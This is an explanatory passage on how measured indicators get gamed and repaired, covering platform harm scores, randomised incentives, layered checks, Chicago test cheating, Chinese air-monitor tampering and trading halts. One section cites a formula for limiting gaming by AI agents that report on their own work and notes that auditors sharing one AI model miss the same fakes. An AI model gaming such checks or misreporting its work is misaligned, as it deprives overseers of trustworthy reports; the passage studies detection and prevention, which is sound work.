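Even a well-chosen set of scores can fail in two ways. Hospitals can neglect what isn't scored. When the American healthcare company PacifiCare began to reward certain procedures in 2003, several measures outside the scheme deteriorated. Hospitals can also break a link between measures that the agency relied on. If the agency publishes only the COVID death rate because pneumonia deaths have always moved with it, a hospital can move its best nurses to the COVID ward. Kabra and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the measures keep moving together after the rewards begin.

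### Equivalent versions with different scores

The same content can often get different scores depending on how it is presented. A detector might rate a harmful clip 0.95 for harm if a video platform shows it with an alarming caption, but 0.15 if the caption is bland. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers regulators who judge a platform by the average harm score of what it recommends.

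They prove that such a measure can be manipulated whenever two equivalent versions of an item have different scores. In the proof, one platform shows only the first version and another shows only the second. Both do the same harm, but their measured averages are 0.95 and 0.15, so a platform can improve its score just by changing captions.

Their repair gives every version the highest score that any equivalent version receives, so both captions score 0.95 and switching between them gains nothing. Any rule that raised scores less would either score equivalent versions differently or rate some version below the detector's score.

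They tried this on an artificial catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item had an original and a disguised version. The platform picked the most profitable mix that stayed within the regulator's limit.

| Limit on the average harm score | Harmful share, scoring each version | Harmful share, after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.15 | 100 percent | 1.2 percent |
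| 0.20 | 100 percent | 7.4 percent |

Before the repair, the platform could pass the strictest of these tests while recommending only harmful content. After the repair, if every harmful item has at least one version that scores 0.85 or more, the true harmful share can't exceed the measured score divided by 0.85, whatever strategy the platform chooses. Limiting the measured score to 0.20 therefore keeps the harmful share to at most 23.5 percent. Using the average score of equivalent versions would also stop the caption trick, but it would only guarantee a harmful share of at most 42.1 percent.

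The guarantee suits a system with many participants because it doesn't depend on predicting what they will try. Authors who rewrite pages for search engines learn from whichever version did well, and they would have nothing to copy if all equivalent versions scored the same. But Burnat and Davidson prove the guarantee only for a single platform and a fixed, published list of which versions count as equivalent. It doesn't cover new disguises that a platform invents. It also sets no meaningful limit if the detector scores every version of a harmful clip below 0.05, because dividing 0.20 by 0.05 gives 400 percent.

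Mistakes in the list also matter even when they are rare. If an auditor labels 99 percent of versions correctly, the platform could still recommend nothing but the mislabeled 1 percent. Burnat and Davidson therefore want auditors to check every version of every harmful item, or at least to limit the chance of error for each one. They have not tested the method on a real platform.

### Keeping the criteria uncertain

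If people don't know what will be measured, they can't concentrate their effort on it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. For the same reason, Bevan and Hood proposed in 2004 that there should be more randomness in how the NHS judged hospitals.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when an employer benefits from keeping workers uncertain about how they will be rewarded. In the model, a worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer announces two possible pay formulas, one favouring each task, and chooses between them at random without telling the worker which one applies.

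A student with ten hours to prepare for an exam on one of two topics faces a similar choice. An hour of study is worth 1.2 marks on topic A and 1 mark on topic B. If the teacher announces topic A, the student spends all ten hours on it. If the teacher will choose the topic by coin toss, studying only A earns 12 marks or none, an average of 6. Splitting the time evenly earns 6 or 5, an average of 5.5. A student who fears a zero will split the time, but one who cares only about the average will still study only A.

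So randomness works by making people nervous, and workers who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that for any random scheme, some open scheme would produce the same total effort with less risk to the worker. The random scheme is better only if the balance between the tasks is worth the added risk. It can't beat the best open scheme if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't need both tasks done. It does best when the worker only slightly prefers one task.

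The condition about risk matters a lot on the internet. Somebody with one website may hesitate to bet everything on one guess about a search engine's criteria. A company with a thousand websites can build 500 for each of two guesses and expect half of them to succeed, so it acts like the student who cares only about the average. Secrecy may therefore restrain small producers more than the large operations that do most to distort the results. Anyone who can test many pages may also work out the criteria soon.

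Randomness would also have done little to protect LIBOR. Eisl and colleagues tested a rule that trims the quotes and then picks one of the rest at random. Manipulation moved the rate by about as much on average as with the trimmed mean, but less predictably. For a trader who pushed the rate every day for a year, that unpredictability would mostly average out.

Randomness has a different use when the danger is that everyone acts at once, as with the varied risk rules for AI traders.

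### Several checks, or one check several times

An organisation can also check claims in several ways and reject any that fail. If each check catches a share s of false claims, it misses 1 − s. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, multiplies these shares to limit how much gaming can pay:

share of false claims that escape = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × …

Three checks that each catch half of false claims let 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, through. Su developed the formula for AI agents that report on their own work, but it applies to any claims. It assumes that the checks fail independently and that the penalty for getting caught is at least as large as the gain from cheating.

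The 12.5 percent is the share of false claims that pass, but false claims can make up a much larger share of the accepted claims. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, 25 of them pass and make up 3 percent of the 825 accepted. If 800 are false, 100 pass and make up a third of the 300 accepted.

Auditors' checks are less independent when they share tools. If three auditors each miss half of the fakes independently, an eighth of the fakes escape all three. But if they all use the same AI model, a fake that fools one fools all three, so half escape. Partial sharing also lets more fakes through. If the checks all succeed or fail together for half of the fakes and are independent for the other half, about 31% escape.

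| Checks, each catching half | Escape if independent | Escape if half the fakes get one shared verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 | 12.5 percent | 31.3 percent |
| 10 | 0.1 percent | 25.0 percent |

After the first few checks, more of the same hardly help, just as with correlated trading models.

Different tools can also miss the same fakes, because some fakes are better than others. Suppose half the fakes are crude and half are skilful, and each check catches 90 percent of the crude ones and 10 percent of the skilful ones, or half overall. Three checks together miss 0.1 percent of the crude fakes and 73 percent of the skilful ones, so about 36 percent of all fakes escape. If the crude fakers then give up, the escape rate doubles although the checks haven't changed.

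Whether checks are independent affects how to spend a budget on them. Four independent $10 checks that each catch half of all distortions together miss 6.25 percent, while one $40 check that catches 90 percent misses 10 percent. But if the four checks are copies of the same software, they miss 50 percent.

### Robustness against fairness, openness and cost

A measure that resists manipulation may be less fair to honest people. A trimmed mean or a median ignores an unusual quote whether it is true or false, so a bank that truthfully reported being in trouble had no more influence on LIBOR than one that lied. Similarly, the median of patients' ratings can stay high while a minority consistently receives terrible care.

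Giving a score less weight helps some honest people and hurts others. Suppose, in Frankel and Kartik's model, that one pupil has an ability 1 point above average and can't game the test, while another has an ability 0.5 above average and a gaming ability of 1. With a weight of 1, the college rates them at 1 and 1.5. With a weight of 0.59, it rates them at 0.59 and 0.64, so the second pupil's undeserved lead almost disappears, but the first gets much less credit than her ability deserves. Frankel and Kartik expect gaming ability to rise with family income, so the weight also affects how much income counts.

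Burnat and Davidson's repair can also be unfair when the auditor's list treats a hateful post and a news report that quotes it as equivalent, because the report then gets the post's score. The repair makes the platform less useful to its owner, too. In their catalogue at a limit of 0.20, usefulness falls from 0.82 to 0.67 on a scale they made up for the test.

Openness can also conflict with robustness, though less than it first seems. Burnat and Davidson's guarantee requires the auditor to publish the rules in advance, while Ederer and colleagues' scheme requires the employer to keep secret only which formula was drawn. The employer can publish both formulas and the odds, and could let an outsider check afterwards that the draw was fair. LIBOR's openness did more damage, because publishing each bank's quote gave banks a reason to submit low quotes to look healthy. Reformers suggested waiting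 three months before publishing the banks' names. Outsiders could still have checked the quotes, but by then a low one would have done little for a bank's reputation.

Adding checks catches more false claims but also flags more honest ones. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims, 14 percent of honest claims will fail at least one. The organisation can pay for a second review of every claim that fails a check, or it can reject only claims that fail at least two. If each check catches half of the false claims, the second option wrongly rejects fewer than 1 percent of honest claims but lets half of the false ones through.

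## How can distortion be detected, and which repairs have worked?

Investigators rarely see anyone distort a number, so they look for traces in the records. They search for patterns that are unlikely under honest reporting, check whether results cluster on the favorable side of a cut-off, or compare the number with a second one that nobody benefits from raising. Only the comparison works when everyone distorts by about the same amount, but it is the least useful method for identifying who did it.

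### Answer sheets in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on behalf of their pupils, for example by changing answers after a test. They had pupils' individual answers to a multiple-choice test taken in grades 3 to 7 of Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes, with each year counted separately.

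One clue was a large gain that didn't last. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by how much its pupils' scores had risen, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest, and ranked the same pupils again a year later:

suspicion = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

If a class ranks at 0.95 this year and its pupils rank at 0.10 the next, its suspicion score is 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A very good teacher's class might also rank at 0.95, but the pupils would keep much of what they had learned. If they rank at 0.50 the next year, the score is 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

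The other clue was the pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may correct the same block of questions on many answer sheets. The researchers therefore looked for unlikely runs of identical answers, answers that were too similar across the class, questions where the similarity was unusually strong, and pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Honest classes sometimes show one of these clues, but rarely both. If the clues were unrelated, only 0.25 percent of classes would be in the top 5 percent for both. Jacob and Levitt measured the slight relationship between the clues among ordinary classes, used it to predict how many classes would be extreme on both without cheating, and counted how many more there were. With their strictest cut-offs, the excess was 1.1 percent of classes on any one test. They concluded that at least 4 to 5 percent of classes had serious cheating each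 year on one or more of four tests.

In spring 2002 the school system let the researchers check the method. It retested over 100 classes a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The researchers had sorted most of the classes into groups beforehand. The table shows average gains in reading since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale.

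| Classes | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Random choice (reading and maths together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than half of their gain, while the classes with apparently good teachers lost none of theirs. This is very strong evidence that the method can tell blatant cheating from good teaching.

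The method is much worse at finding mild cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by correcting three consecutive answers on real answer sheets for a quarter of a class, it caught only 4 percent of cases. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60 percent. If many teachers each changed a few answers, the method would miss most of them.

Cheating by every teacher would be even harder to detect, because the method compares each class with the others. If every teacher in Chicago raised scores by the same amount, every class would keep its rank. The altered answers would also look normal, because the researchers judged each pupil's answers against those of similar pupils.

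The method did show that separate teachers responded to the same pressure. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and began to hold back pupils in some grades who scored below a minimum. In classes well below average, the estimated rate of cheating on a given test rose by about 0.4 percentage points after the probation policy and 0.65 after the policy of holding pupils back. Classes well above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

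### Blue-sky days in China

A cut-off gives people a reason to distort some results and leave others alone. In the 2000s, the Chinese government graded 113 cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed within a limit of 100. From 2006 to 2010, cities with automatic monitoring systems earned points for air quality by this formula, where p is the share of blue-sky days:

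points = 20 × (p − 30 percent) / 55 percent

A city earned the maximum of 20 points if 85 percent of the days in a year were blue-sky days. Below that share, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point, whether the day's index was 99 or 40. An official whose city had just missed the limit on a given day could gain by lowering the reading slightly. On a very dirty day, a small change would be pointless and one large enough to matter would be too obvious.

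Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested for this by checking ten years of daily data from the 113 cities for a sudden drop in the number of days as pollution crossed the limit. For example, if a city reported 60 days just inside the limit and only 40 just outside, they would test whether chance could plausibly explain the gap.

A cluster of good days doesn't necessarily mean that a city reported dishonestly. Cities sometimes closed factories or restricted fuel to meet their targets, and this did clean the air. But pollution also depends on the weather, so no city could control it precisely enough to land just inside the limit repeatedly. Ghanem and Zhang therefore treated a sharp jump at the limit, rather than a cluster, as the warning sign.

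They found the pattern for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) in 61 cities, or 55 percent of their sample. About 5 percent would be expected by chance. They found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue-sky, so a general fault in the cities' record-keeping is an unlikely explanation.

Ghanem and Zhang used confidential measurements of each pollutant because the published index can falsely suggest manipulation. For some pollutants, the formula that converts concentrations into the index changes at exactly 100, which creates a jump there even if every city reports honestly.

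A city that subtracts the same amount from every reading creates no jump, because its whole record shifts down without changing shape. Ghanem and Zhang thought this kind of cheating was unlikely. They also paired cities with similar geography and compared their reports on days with the same visibility and weather. Suspicious differences were more likely on clear days with little wind, when a false report is harder to notice, but the formal test couldn't show which city in a pair was responsible.

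### Tests that nobody teaches to

If schools teach to one test, their pupils should do worse on another test of the same subject. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) checked this in a large, poor, unnamed American school district in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*.

The district used one commercial test until 1986, then switched to another. Scores on both are in school grades and months, so 3.7 is the national average for pupils seven months into third grade. In mathematics, the median school's score fell from about 4.3 on the old test to 3.7 on the new one, then climbed back to 4.3 by 1990. When the researchers gave the old test again that year to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, the median was only about 3.8, so results had improved on the new test but worsened on the old one.

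Pupils who took both tests in 1990 did much better on the familiar one. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on the district's own test and the 51st on the old one. The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content with different kinds of questions, and it gave a gap of 15 percentile points. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that they had calibrated it on pupils in Colorado who knew neither test. Harder questions therefore shouldn't account for the gap. Reading results were less consistent, and one comparison showed almost no difference.

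Low effort on a test that doesn't count can't explain a gap of 15 or 16 percentile points. Koretz and colleagues checked this by giving some pupils a second version of the district's own test, also with nothing at stake, and the median scores were within two percentile points of the official ones.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critical article, objects that the study doesn't name the district or the tests, which makes it hard to check, and that the researchers wrongly dismissed deliberate cheating by teachers as a cause. A gap between scores on two tests can't show whether cheating or narrow teaching caused it. The scores misled parents either way, but the two causes need different repairs. Locking up the answer sheets would stop the cheating but not the months of practice on one kind of question.

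States can make the same comparison with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no rewards or penalties. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP, according to Education Week (2008). *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reports that fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on both tests between 1994 and 1998, by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test and by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP.

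Such a gap indicates inflation only if the tests measure the same thing. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) compared the Texas tests question by question. Differences in skills and format could explain why fourth-graders improved more on the state test, but not why eighth-graders did. So the fourth-grade gap that Klein and colleagues found may partly reflect real learning of skills that NAEP tests less.

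### Whose fault is a joint result?

Suppose pupils in a state gain 5 points more on the state test than on NAEP. Every school may have inflated its scores by 5 points, or half the schools may have inflated theirs by 10. NAEP results can't show which happened because NAEP doesn't publish them for individual schools. The Chicago method can identify a classroom, but not whether the teacher, the principal or the person in charge of the tests changed the answers.

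Blame is hard to divide even when investigators know exactly what everyone did. For example, a city might warn its residents whenever the average reading from three districts reaches 100. If the true reading is 110 everywhere but each district subtracts 15, the average is 95 and nobody gets a warning. If any one district had reported its true reading, the average would have been 100 and the city would have warned people, so each district seems responsible for the whole failure.

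If each district instead subtracts 30, the average is 80. With one honest district it would still have been only 90, so each can truthfully say that its own honesty would not have changed the outcome. Testing whether the outcome would have happened without a given district's distortion therefore clears all three, even though they behaved worse than before.

This makes it more practical to punish each false report than to assign shares of the damage. Punishment doesn't help when the separate acts are legal and sensible, as with the bookselling formulas, so only the system can be repaired.

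### Taking the readings out of local hands

China began to automate its air monitoring in 2012. Until then, local offices collected readings and submitted them to the central authority, which didn't check them, so the offices could leave out very dirty hours or report lower numbers. Under the new system, stations send their readings to the central government in real time, and an alert goes off if readings from nearby stations are inconsistent. A daily PM10 figure also requires at least 20 hours of readings, up from 12.

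Each city switched to automated monitoring on a known date, so *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reports from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no change at the switch, and the instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so cities had most likely been hiding part of their pollution.

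The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that waited for the official deadline, which suggests that it didn't result from cities choosing a convenient date for the switch. Reported levels also stayed higher for the following year, and Greenstone and colleagues found no crowding of results inside the limits after automation.

The size of the jump suggests that many cities did more than slightly lower readings on borderline days. Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer ones. The studies covered different periods, but they also used different tests. Looking for a jump at the limit can reveal careful adjustments near it, but could miss a city that lowered all its readings by a lot.

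Automation made it harder to falsify reports, so some officials altered the air that the monitors sampled. In March 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into sampling equipment to filter out smog particles. Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reports that one of them told the court he was under "immense pressure" because performance reviews depended on the readings. He received 17 months in prison. According to Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors*, the national oversight body had become suspicious because of the data. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that China's top court and prosecutors made such tampering a crime in December 2016.

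A more common response, and a legal one, was for cities to clean the air around the monitors first. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes 121 official documents from 72 cities that mention special measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust control. Satellite data also showed that industrial activity became 10.1 percent less likely within three kilometres of a monitor. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* estimates that pollution next to automated monitors fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away.

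This slightly exaggerates a city's progress. If pollution fell by 10 percent in the rest of a city and the air near the monitors was another 3.2 percent cleaner, the monitors would show a fall of about 13 percent. People who live near the monitors also do breathe cleaner air. Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that the monitors led officials to act against more polluting firms and reduced pollution overall.

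Closer monitoring of one number can also shift manipulation to another. *E vs G* links the new monitoring system to companies manipulating their reported earnings. In 2016 the central government transferred data collection from the cities to outside operators, but local officials might try to influence them too. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* notes that researchers know little about whether such monitors can be compromised.

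### Stopping the market

Trading halts address a different problem, because the prices they interrupt are real. A halt gives buyers time to arrive and traders time to find out why prices are falling. During the Flash Crash of 2010, futures began to recover after a five-second halt. But investors know the rule in advance and may sell sooner to get out before a halt.

After 2010, American exchanges introduced price limits for individual securities. Trading in a security stops for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. On August 24, 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a plunge in China, and the limits caused 1,278 halts in 471 securities. The S&P 500 never fell the 7 percent that would have stopped trading across the whole market, and it closed down 3.9 percent.

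The halts probably stopped some absurd trades, like the one-cent Accenture sales of 2010, but halting one security to calm its price also removed information that dealers needed to price others. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. When some of the shares in a basket weren't trading, dealers couldn't value the basket accurately or protect themselves against a loss, so many held back. Some funds briefly fell by 20 percent or more, much further than the shares they held, which triggered more halts. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

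On January 4, 2016, China introduced a rule to halt trading across its whole stock market when prices fell sharply. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first afternoon and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

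An approaching trading halt can speed up selling, which economists call the magnet effect. A fund that needs to raise cash today might lose an extra 1 percent by selling in a hurry, but 5 percent if it gets locked in overnight. It does better to sell at once if the chance of an early close is above 20 percent. When the market is down 3 percent, that chance may be 5 percent, so the fund waits. When the market is down 6 percent, the chance may be 60 percent, so it sells. Its sale pushes the market closer to the level that triggers a halt, which raises the chance of an early close for everyone else. Buyers have a reason to wait, since shares may be cheaper tomorrow.

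China's limits were unusually close together. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the market for the day. On January 7 that fall took about two minutes. In the United States, the limits for the whole market are 7, 13 and 20 percent, and only the 20 percent limit ends the day's trading. The market reached the 7 percent limit on four days in March 2020 but did not reach 13 percent on any of them.

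Chinese investors had reasons to sell besides the breaker. They were worried about a weak economy, a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, which was due that week. The index fell about 5 percent again on January 11, when no breaker was in force. But it didn't go on to fall 7 percent that day, which fits the view that the rule had made the earlier falls faster.

### What the repairs shared, and what they cost

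The Chinese monitors and the Chicago retest both took the evidence away from the people it judged. Neither gave cities or teachers a weaker reason to cheat. China kept its PM10 instruments and changed who could handle the readings, and reported pollution rose at once. In Chicago, teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat, so having teachers swap classes may be a cheap safeguard. (Only third-grade teachers could test their own pupils, so something else about third grade may explain part of the difference.)

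Both repairs also relied on a second source of information. An alert that compares neighbouring stations can catch one city with a blocked monitor, but it would miss a region where every station reads equally low. Satellites can catch both problems because their errors have nothing to do with local officials. Independent checks have the same advantage over several copies of one check.

Market halts can't use this method, since nobody is hiding the price. The American limits did better than the Chinese breaker mainly because they gave investors less reason to rush. A five-minute stop in one share is a nuisance, but an early close can leave a fund without the cash it needs. Setting different limits for different securities also spreads out the halts, as varied risk rules spread out sales by Kohli's simulated AI traders. Spreading out halts can create a new problem when one price depends on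 many others, as happened with fund prices in August 2015.

The Chinese system was expected to cost over 2 billion yuan, about 1.25 million yuan for each of its 1,600 stations, though most of the money went on equipment to measure pollutants that the old system hadn't covered. The public gained something from it, as online searches for face masks about tripled right after automation and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent. Some of this increase came from publicity about the change rather than from the more accurate readings. Retesting a hundred classes costs far less, but it catches only cheats whom someone already suspects.

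An unrewarded comparison test is cheap to run, but the authority can't use it to reward or punish anyone. If Texas had paid teachers for their pupils' NAEP results, schools would have started preparing for NAEP, and the state would have needed another test to check those results. Each pupil who takes NAEP answers only a sample of its questions, and no school gets a score, so schools have little to gain by drilling for it. Because of this design, NAEP also can't be used to find out which schools inflated their results.
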